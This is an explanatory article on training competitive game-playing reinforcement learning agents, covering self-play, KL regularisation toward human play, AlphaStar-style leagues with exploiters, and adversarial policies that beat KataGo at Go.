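# Anchoring competitive reinforcement learning agents to human play and diverse opponent leagues

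## Why an agent trained only to win can fail with people

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. In a competitive game, the reward can be just +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given once at the end. Agents trained on little more than this have beaten the best human players of chess, Go and poker. But some agents trained this way lose to kinds of opponents they never met in training, and some play badly when a game requires them to cooperate with people. Researchers working on StarCraft II, Diplomacy and similar games developed two remedies. One is to train the agent against a varied league of opponents, some of which are trained only to find weaknesses. The other is to penalise the agent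 for moving away from a policy learned from records of human play.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent needs to play many games to improve its policy, and human opponents are too slow and too few to supply them. Agents therefore usually train by self-play, in which their opponents and partners are copies of themselves. Copies require only computing time, and they get better as the agent does. Behavioural cloning instead trains the network to predict the actions that people took in recorded play, without using a reward. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that clones of expert players are much weaker than the experts in games that demand complex planning.

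### StarCraft II and Diplomacy

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy video game, usually played between two players. Each player gathers minerals and gas, spends them on buildings that produce units, and raises an army. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues turned the game into a research environment in *StarCraft II* (2017). They put the length of a match at a few minutes to an hour and the number of possible actions at roughly 10⁸. Players generally see only the parts of the map where they have units, so they must send scouts to learn what the opponent is building. A choice of units in the opening minutes may prove right or wrong only much later, when the armies meet.

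Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe with 75 locations. Of these, 34 are "supply centres", and a player who holds 18 of them wins. All players give their orders simultaneously. An order tells a unit to hold, to move, to support another unit, or to carry an army across water. Attacks usually need support, which can come from another player's units but counts only if it matches the supported unit's order exactly. Much of the game therefore consists of alliances, which can break at any turn. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk and can signal only through their moves. If a game ends in a draw, the surviving players split one point in proportion to the squares of their centre counts. Seven equally good players each average one seventh of a point, or 14.3%.

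### What self-play guarantees

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas players in a general-sum game can gain or lose together. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given set of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when both pick each of the three signs with equal probability.

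In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its half of an equilibrium scores at least its equilibrium score, *v*, on average against any opponent, including those it has never met. If an opponent could push the agent below *v* by changing policy, the opponent would gain from the change, and the original pair of policies would not be an equilibrium. In an evenly balanced game, the agent therefore does not lose in the long run. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) note in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that if self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, which makes the resulting policy unexploitable in a game such as Go.

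The proof needs both conditions. In a general-sum game, the other player may change its policy, gain nothing, and still leave the agent much worse off, because both can lose together. With three or more players, the agent is not protected even if the game is zero-sum. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a small example. One player can relax or defend, and each of two others attacks either that player or the other attacker. In one equilibrium, the first player relaxes and the other two attack each other. If only one attacker switches to the relaxed player, it gains nothing, because what it wins there it loses to the rival still attacking it. If both switch at once, the relaxed player loses to both, though it never left its equilibrium policy. Seven-player Diplomacy is zero-sum, but an agent playing it is exposed to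 this kind of joint change.

Self-play can still succeed without this guarantee, and it has produced agents that beat professionals at six-player poker. MacQueen and Wright's explanation is that some games with many players behave almost like a set of separate two-player games. They prove that self-play keeps a limited form of the guarantee in such games if a further stability condition holds. Diplomacy seems unlikely to behave this way, because a third player's support often decides whether an attack works.

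### The win rate as a proxy

The designer usually wants an agent that does well with whomever it meets. Training measures only the agent's win rate against the opponents it meets in training, which is a proxy for that aim. The risk of relying on a proxy is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give the example of exam marks, which track knowledge until students have enough reason to cheat. They also trained policies on a proxy reward in small simulated environments and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

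Karwowski and colleagues' proxies were faulty reward functions. A game's reward can measure winning exactly, but the proxy can still go wrong through the choice of opponents. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a finite set of training data as a separate source of misspecification, because the data define the objective on only part of the possible inputs. Self-play is an extreme case because the agent faces only one opponent at a time, a copy of itself. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, an agent of any strength will on average draw against an exact copy of itself, so the score gives no information about its quality.

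### Too few opponents

A policy can play well against every opponent it has met and still lose badly to an unfamiliar one. Exploitability measures this weakness as the amount an opponent trained specifically against the policy can win from it. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, that opponent wins nothing on average against an exact equilibrium policy. In very large games, training only approximates an equilibrium, and the approximation can be poor.

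In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent named DORA by self-play, without data from human games, on a two-player variant of Diplomacy that sets France against Austria on the full map. DORA then played 26 games against top human players of the variant, who could practise against it as often as they liked beforehand. It took 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck, and was superhuman by that measure.

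The researchers next froze DORA and trained exploiters, agents trained only to beat it. The best exploiter won 90.5% of its games. When DORA used extra computation during play to search for better orders, the figure fell only to 85.8%. A more standard training method produced an exploiter that won 77.0% against the same frozen agent. Such win rates are therefore lower bounds on how exploitable an agent is, because they depend on the exploiter's skill as well as the agent's weaknesses.

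The two sets of results are consistent. The human experts had practice games and still lost heavily, so people evidently do not find the weakness easily. Bakhtin and colleagues add that exploiting a fixed agent in a simultaneous-move game is much easier than building an agent without weaknesses, because the exploiter does not have to balance the probabilities of its own actions. Human habits play no part in this failure. The natural remedy is a wider range of opponents, though more computation could also fix it in principle.

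### The wrong convention

Computation does not help with the other failure, which involves conventions. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the others use it too. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. Each scores 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. In this example, people choose right 95% of the time.

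| Agent's probability of choosing right | Score with its own copy | Score with people | KL divergence from people's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.275 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Self-play can turn an agent that picks a side of the road at random into one that always chooses left. If chance makes left slightly more frequent, left scores slightly better with a copy of itself, so training makes it more frequent still. The agent's score with its copy rises from 0.5 to 1.0, while its score with people falls from 0.5 to 0.05. An agent that drifted towards the right would also reach 1.0 with its copy, but only that agent would coordinate well with people. MacQueen and Wright use "vulnerability" for the drop from the training score to the worst score against a given set of newcomers.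 For the left-choosing agent among people, it is 0.95.

The second row of the table shows a perfect clone of human behaviour. It scores lower with people than the agent that always goes right, because it also copies their occasional lapses. Being human-compatible, meaning playing well with and against people who follow human conventions, is therefore different from resembling them.

The last column measures that resemblance. KL divergence says how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the agent's policy π and a fixed human policy τ (the anchor policy, in work that uses it for a penalty) the definition is

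D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / τ(a) ),

with the sum running over the actions *a*. For the agent that picks each side half the time, this gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) = −0.32 + 1.15 = 0.83. The order matters: with π and τ exchanged the result is 0.49. The measure is zero when the two policies are equal, and it grows steeply when the agent favours an action that people rarely take. Always choosing right costs 0.05 and always choosing left costs 3.00. A penalty in proportion to the divergence therefore separates two agents that the self-play score leaves tied.

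Variety among training partners does not by itself show an agent which convention people follow. If half the partners keep left and half keep right, either choice scores 0.5, and the reward does not indicate which half resembles people. More computation does not solve this problem either, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. With enough computation, self-play can solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, but an agent that had to invent its own language in a cooperative game would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long it trained.

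Lerer and Peysakhovich found that agents trained separately can learn incompatible conventions. In one simulation, ten agents moved about a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent moved into a group with the opposite habit scored worse. In a second experiment, a "speaker" had to name one of three landmarks to a "listener" using a vocabulary of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give the landmarks different symbols, and agents that had trained separately failed to understand each other.

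*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) tests for this problem without human players by using cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The usual test bed is Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Agents trained by self-play can settle on private codes, such as hinting "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left", an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023). The Other-Play training method was meant to discourage such codes, but in the three-player results of *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents still averaged 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 with separately trained partners.

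Hanabi is purely cooperative, but Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in seven-player Diplomacy, which people play to win. They trained an agent called DORA from scratch on the full game and ran test games in which one agent played with six copies of a different agent. Their main comparison was SearchBot, which combines learning from human games with a short search. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021), who developed SearchBot, report that it ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website. DipNet is an older, weaker program that imitates human play.

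| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent (equal play: 14.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |

A group of DORAs easily beats a lone SearchBot, but a lone DORA among SearchBots gets less than an equal share of the points. A lone agent can do well against six identical opponents, as SearchBot did when it took nearly half the points against six DipNets. DORA scored less than half as much against the same six. Weakness is an even less likely explanation for the results between two runs of DORA, since both used the same algorithm and differed only in their random starting point. Bakhtin and colleagues tentatively conclude that each run settles into its own equilibrium, in which outsiders cannot compete.

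The researchers also ran a closely related learning procedure that started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose candidate moves. That agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots and 3.2% against six DORAs. The researchers stopped its training early, so its starting point was not the only difference from DORA. Every opponent in these seven-player tests was a program, so the scores measure how well an agent fits in with imitations of human play, not with people.

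## How a league chooses opponents and uses exploiters

An agent that trains only against its latest copy can keep beating the previous version without making progress. In many games, strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no strategy beats all the others. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post about its StarCraft II agent, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. If an agent mostly plays rock, training against a copy of itself shifts it to paper. Training against a copy that mostly plays paper then shifts it to scissors, and the next round returns it to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first. DeepMind calls this forgetting, because the agent loses the ability to beat opponents it could once beat. Such cycles are common in StarCraft II, where the strengths and weaknesses of different units balance in a similar way.

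### Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles

The older remedies keep past opponents in training. In fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. If a series in rock-paper-scissors begins with rock, the best response is paper. Paper is also the best response to an even mix of rock and paper, because it wins half the time and ties otherwise, whereas scissors wins half the time and loses half. Scissors becomes the best response only when paper is frequent enough, and rock returns later still. The series keeps cycling through the three moves in longer and longer runs, while their shares approach one third each.

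In two-player zero-sum games, the average converges to a Nash equilibrium, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), the main account of AlphaStar. The newest policy may not converge. In the example, each new policy plays only one sign, so an opponent can beat it every time.

Fictitious self-play applies the idea to neural networks. The training program saves a frozen copy of the agent at intervals and draws the agent's opponents from these copies with equal probability. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles and league training as variants of one procedure. All three train new policies against a mixture from a pool of past ones, but they set the mixture differently.

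Policy-space response oracles, a method from 2017, finds the mixture of opponents by solving a smaller game. A move in this game is to pick a policy from the pool, and the pay-offs come from the results of playing the pool's policies against one another. The mixture is a Nash equilibrium of this game, and the best response to it joins the pool. If the pool holds rock and paper, the equilibrium puts all the weight on paper, whereas fictitious play would still give rock half. The best response is scissors. Once all three signs are in the pool, the equilibrium gives each of them one third, and no further policy can gain against it. The procedure ends after three policies here, but in StarCraft II every best response would need a long training run.

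### Prioritised sampling

DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues point to the many games that an agent wastes on old players it already beats almost every time. Their alternative, prioritised fictitious self-play, takes account of the agent's record against each opponent. Let x be the probability that the learning agent beats a given frozen opponent B. The program draws B from the candidates with probability

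P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all candidates C and f is a weighting function. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that beat the agent most often. A larger exponent p concentrates the games on fewer of them. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the agent's own level.

Suppose the pool holds three opponents, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.90, gives shares of about 1%, 28% and 71%. Under x(1 − x), the weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50.

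| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Share with equal draws | Share with (1 − x)^p, p = 1 | Share with (1 − x)^p, p = 2 | Share with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

An opponent that the agent always beats gets no games under either function. An opponent that it never beats gets the largest possible weight under (1 − x)^p and zero weight under x(1 − x).

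The effect is greater in a large pool. An agent might beat 99 old players 95% of the time and one new exploiter only 10% of the time, for an average win rate of 94.15%. If it could raise its win rate against the exploiter to 90% by giving up one percentage point against each of the others, its average would fall to 93.96%, so training against opponents drawn with equal probability would not reward the defence. With p = 2, the exploiter has a weight of 0.81 and the other 99 players have a combined weight of 0.25, so the exploiter accounts for 77% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's worst result, whereas fictitious self-play maximises the average.

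An agent that faces the hardest opponents may lose nearly every game and learn little about which actions helped, so Vinyals and colleagues weight opponents by x(1 − x) for struggling main agents and for the exploiters that attack them.

### The three kinds of agent in AlphaStar's league

A StarCraft II player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. All of them started from networks that imitated human players, and a penalty kept them close to those networks. During training, the program regularly froze copies of the agents and added the copies to the league as permanent opponents, called players.

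The three kinds of agent differ in which opponents they play, when the program freezes a copy of them, and how often it resets them to the imitation network. A step is one decision by an agent.

| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents, all past players, and a special group of past players | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | Never |
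| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their earlier copies while it is losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps | With 25% probability after every copy |

The main agents are the ones that DeepMind meant to use. They play 35% of their games as self-play, including matches between main agents of different races. Another 50% are against past players of every kind, chosen by prioritised sampling. The remaining 15% are against past main exploiters and "forgotten" copies of main agents, which the agent can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents, this share also goes to self-play.

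A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents. Each time it restarts from the imitation network, it may lose almost every game at first. While it wins less than 20% of the time, half its games are against earlier copies of the main agents, drawn with weights x(1 − x), to give it easier opponents to learn from. A league exploiter trains against all past players and looks for a strategy that none of them can beat. An exploiter of either kind doesn't have to play well in general, and its strategy may be easy to beat once an opponent knows it.

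Suppose the main Protoss agent defends poorly against early flying units. A main exploiter may discover an attack with such units, practise it against older copies of the main agents, and then use it against the three current ones. Once it wins over 70% of its games against all three, the program freezes a copy and resets the exploiter to look for another weakness. The main agent often faces the frozen copy in training because it is one of its hardest opponents. As the main agent learns the defence, its win rate rises and the copy appears less often. If it later forgets the defence, its win rate drops and the copy appears more often again. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws in the player's game rather than trying to beat everyone.

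How much training an exploiter gets between resets matters a great deal. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) converts AlphaStar's step counts into time. On AlphaStar's hardware, a main exploiter trained for at most about 24 hours before a reset, and a league exploiter averaged about two days between resets. Each main agent added a copy of itself to the league about every 12 hours.

The exploiters did become specialists. Vinyals and colleagues counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles among the league's players in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found around 3,000,000 cycles with at least one exploiter and around 200 among main agents alone. The league held more exploiters than main agents, but this explains only part of the gap. With a copy every 12 hours, about 260 of the almost 900 players would have been frozen main agents. On that estimate, about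 one in 40 groups of three that include an exploiter forms a cycle, compared with about one in 15,000 groups of three main agents.

### What each part of the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setting, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and 10¹⁰ steps of training, or about two and a half days at the full league's pace. Except where they varied the opponents, the main agents played half their games in self-play and half against prioritised past players. They rated the main agents on the Elo scale, on which a larger rating gap means a more one-sided match.

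| Agents in the league | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the expected result of a match between two leagues when both select their agents according to a Nash equilibrium of the game between the leagues. Adding exploiters raises it because they train the main agents and can also be selected for matches. The Elo ratings are therefore better evidence that the main agents improved.

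Even those ratings may make the leagues with exploiters look better than they were. The test opponents were 17 agents with specific strategies, 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full league. Main agents trained with league exploiters had already played opponents like those exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues also do not say whether the limit of 10¹⁰ steps applied to each agent or to the whole league. If it applied to each agent, the larger leagues used more computation in total.

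A separate comparison, without exploiters, varied the choice of opponents. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| Past players, equal draws (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | 69% |
| Past players, prioritised | 1273 | 70% |
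| Half self-play, half prioritised past players | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the mix, but it forgot more. At a typical point in training, it beat some earlier version of itself only 46% of the time. Training only on past players largely prevented this but lowered Elo by several hundred points. Prioritised sampling recovered 130 of those points, and using self-play in half the games recovered the rest. Adding past players to self-play raised Elo by just 21 points, so a designer who looked only at Elo would see little reason to do it.

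### Results of the full league

The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Each of the 12 learning agents had its own hardware and ran 16,000 matches at once. Nine of the 12 were exploiters, so about three quarters of the computation went into agents that DeepMind never intended to field.

DeepMind tested the main agents on Battle.net, the game's online matchmaking service, under anonymous accounts. With imitation training alone, they averaged a rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked human players. After 27 days in the league, they were in the top 0.5%. After 44 days, in a final test of 30 games per race, their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest division, with all three races.

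The gain over imitation came from reinforcement learning as a whole, and the ladder test did not include an agent trained without a league for comparison. The test also could not show how well AlphaStar would play against someone who had studied it. Vinyals and colleagues state that the test conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

The researchers tested robustness with 17 held-out agents, which never took part in the league. Each had learned to follow a particular human strategy, such as an attack with early flying units or a "cannon rush", which places defensive towers near the opponent's base. The main agents did better against these agents as training went on, which is evidence that they learned more than how to beat the league's own players. But the held-out strategies came from human games, and the league also began with networks trained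 to imitate human games, so the test is weaker evidence of robustness against strategies that people do not use.

Vinyals and colleagues also calculated the Nash equilibrium over all players at different times. It gave most weight to recent players, whereas under constant cycling old players would have kept returning to it. One player, created on day 20, stayed in the equilibrium for five days before being completely dominated by newer players.

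The main exploiters did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents became more robust. Han and colleagues argue from the same results that main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents late in training, and that the computation would have been better used elsewhere. A main agent with 40 days of training may beat a one-day-old exploiter through skill alone, even if the main agent still has a weakness that a longer search would find.

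### Smaller leagues

Han and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt the league on a much smaller scale. Their agents played only Zerg against Zerg on one map, and the system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They began with a close copy of AlphaStar's design, using one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents improved, but in several runs the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the exploiters also showed little variety.

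The researchers trace much of the failure to the resets. Giving each exploiter as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per period and left the league with very few players. With shorter periods, exploiters reset to the imitation network could hardly catch up with a main agent that was never reset. The imitation network was also weaker than AlphaStar's, and playing only one race reduced the range of strategies to discover.

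They responded with new kinds of exploiters. "Specific exploiters" start from networks that imitate human games with a particular unit or strategy. "Adaptive evolutionary exploiters" can continue from an earlier exploiter that still beats the main agent 20% to 50% of the time. If there is none, they go back to an imitation network. This way, training builds on attacks that nearly work and drops those that no longer do.

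In one-week tests with equal hardware, the more varied league produced clearly stronger main agents than the copy of AlphaStar's design. The league as a whole was only slightly stronger, which suggests that the main agents benefited more from the variety of their opponents than from their strength. After 57 days of training, the final agent won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. Two were Grandmasters, and the other two ranked one division lower and normally played other races. The wins can't be credited to the new exploiters alone, because the final agent also learned from hand-written rules and, late in training, from a penalty for diverging from a copy of itself from about 12 hours earlier.

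Another way to save computation is to make each exploiter learn faster. An exploiter normally learns only at the end of a game whether its actions worked. But its opponent is a frozen network, and that network contains an estimate of how well the opponent is doing. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use this estimate as an additional signal. After each action that does not end the game, the exploiter's reward is

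r′ = r − αγ max_a Q(s′, a).

Here r is the ordinary game reward, s′ is the next situation, and Q is the main agent's estimate of its future score if it takes action a. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and α is a small weight. The exploiter gets more reward for reaching situations where the main agent expects a low score. The researchers shift this extra term so that it is never positive, because otherwise an exploiter could prolong a game to collect it.

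They tested the method in For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game. Their league had one main agent and one main exploiter, with no league exploiters and no human data. An exploiter counted as finished when it beat the frozen main agent in 85% of duels. In 100 hours, the modified league produced 16 finished exploiters and the ordinary one produced 13. In a separate comparison of four leagues, the main agent trained with the new exploiters won 66% to 80% of its duels against the other three leagues' main agents. These matches used only the best training run of each league, and they do not measure exploitability.

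The extra signal is only as accurate as the main agent's evaluations. In Connect 4, Bairamian and colleagues trained one learner only on the evaluations of an opponent that looked three moves ahead, and it failed to learn. A learner that combined these evaluations with the game result learned faster than one given the result alone. Exploiters could face a similar problem, because the main agent's most serious weaknesses may lie in situations it wrongly evaluates as safe. There, the extra signal would mislead the exploiter, and only the game result could correct it.

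### When the extra machinery pays

With limited computing, training against past copies of an agent can slow its learning. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) compared three sets of training opponents in a four-player card game. Each agent trained for 320,000 games on a laptop. One agent played only against its current self, another also played against up to 20 saved copies, and a third played against a fixed rule-based program called Smart. The table shows their win rates against three copies of a scripted opponent, where an equal share would be 25%.

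| Training opponents | Against random play | Against a simple greedy program | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Pool with saved copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent that trained only against Smart did worst even against Smart. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent leads to a narrow range of situations, while playing against saved copies uses up games on mistakes that the agent no longer makes. The differences between self-play and the pool are small. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, and chance in the test games alone could easily produce a gap of two points. But self-play and the pool ranked in the same order in all three tests with a second learning algorithm. The result also agrees with AlphaStar's short experiments, in which fictitious self-play had a much lower Elo than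 plain self-play. Patwa did not test for forgetting or train exploiters against the agents, so the study does not cover the problems that leagues are meant to solve.

Even an agent with a large training budget can do without exploiters. OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2, trained against a simpler pool that Bairamian and colleagues describe as its own past versions. Han and colleagues put its hardware at 1,536 graphics processors and 172,800 processor cores. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players, with simplified rules and a restricted choice of characters. Its success shows that training against past versions can be enough for very strong play, though exploiters might still have helped. Like AlphaStar's 99.8%, the 99.4% figure measures results against ordinary human opponents, not against a player who searches for weaknesses.

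*FightLadder* (2024) compares several methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II, with the same character on both sides. The table lists the best agents from each method. The paired numbers are for agents on the left and right of the screen. Exploitability is the win rate of a newly trained exploiter.

| Method | Training steps (millions) | Elo | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning independently | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
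| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league had the highest rating on the left and nearly the highest on the right, but it used about 14 times as many steps as independent learning and almost four times as many as policy-space response oracles. It was about as exploitable as the other methods. In this game, league training improved play against the other agents in the comparison but gave little protection against a new attacker.

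Adding exploiters is therefore most likely to help when three conditions hold. The game must contain specialist strategies that self-play misses, because otherwise exploiters have little to find. The exploiters also need a good and varied starting point, which AlphaStar's had in its imitation networks and the Tencent copy's largely lacked. They must also train long enough between resets to become strong opponents. A designer can check this last condition during training by recording how often exploiters reach the 70% win rate before their time runs out. If they rarely do, training a single exploiter for longer against a frozen main agent can show whether the agent has become robust or the exploiters had too little time.

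## Weaknesses that remain after training against exploiters

A league shows how well an agent does against the opponents in it. Vinyals and colleagues cautioned that AlphaStar's ladder games did not test it against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. Some opponents beat it even without that preparation. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues point to replays released by DeepMind in which Grandmaster players easily won with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They add that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often did not know what its opponent was building. AlphaStar had improved against the held-out test agents, whose strategies included a cannon rush, but evidently it could still lose to a skilled person using the same strategy.

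### ROA-Star's directed exploiters

Huang and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league for one race, Protoss, on one map. In their copy, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The researchers suspected that exploring so many strategies without direction no longer produced any that worked against a strong opponent. Their own system, ROA-Star, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, gives most exploiters a goal.

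The goals are 193 strategies that the researchers extracted from about 121,000 human games. Each consists mainly of the first 20 buildings and units in a player's build order. The main agent practises these strategies during training, and the system records how often the agent wins with each one and how far it strays from the build order. "Exploitative" exploiters start as copies of the current main agent and refine one of its most successful strategies. "Explorative" exploiters start from the imitation network and learn a strategy that the main agent executes badly. Each exploiter keeps its goal until its next reset.

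AlphaStar's reward for following a build order measured overall similarity, so an agent could earn it by building the common units and skipping the critical ones. Explorative exploiters instead earn reward for each correct item only up to their first mistake. In tests on six rare build orders, exploiters with the new reward and extra training on the item they had missed built the last item in 50% to 80% of the games in which they had completed everything before it. With AlphaStar's reward, they never built it.

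ROA-Star also trains a network on human games to predict the opponent's hidden buildings and research from the units in view. The agent receives this network's summary as an extra input. It also receives a reward every 30 seconds if the prediction has become more accurate, which encourages scouting.

After five days of training on equal hardware, the copy of AlphaStar won only 6% of its games against its hardest opponent among the main agents compared. Either change alone raised this to about 20%, and both together to 50%. After ten days, the researchers tested the two main agents against every agent from both leagues. ROA-Star won 84% of its games on average and 44% against its hardest opponent, compared with 70% and 1% for the copy. However, ROA-Star had trained against many of the exploiters in this test, and the researchers did not train new ones against the finished agents.

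Their test against people came closer to measuring exploitation. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th among Protoss players, each played 20 games against ROA-Star, which had trained for 50 days. They played in two sessions a week apart and could study replays during breaks. ROA-Star won 10, 12 and 10 games. It led all three early on, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Against each of the two players who tied with it, it won the opening best-of-five match and then only 7 of the remaining 15 to 17 games. Huang and colleagues take the final scores as evidence of robustness, because no player found a strategy that kept winning. However, there were too few games to tell where the decline would have stopped.

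### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The clearest measurements come from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, capture groups by surrounding them, and compete for territory. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the experiments, learned by self-play. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much.

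Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents called adversaries against a frozen KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They began with random networks, learned only from their own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so training started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones that searched more.

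The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new "cyclic" adversary induces KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting that the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games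 when KataGo used ten million visits. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single graphics processor. That was 14% of KataGo's training computation by the estimate used at the time, or 10% by a later one.

This adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but people can copy its method. A Go expert on the team studied its games and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people used the same kind of attack against several other Go programs. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, including by strong players, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

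### New attacks on the defended programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half the compute of the original attack, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

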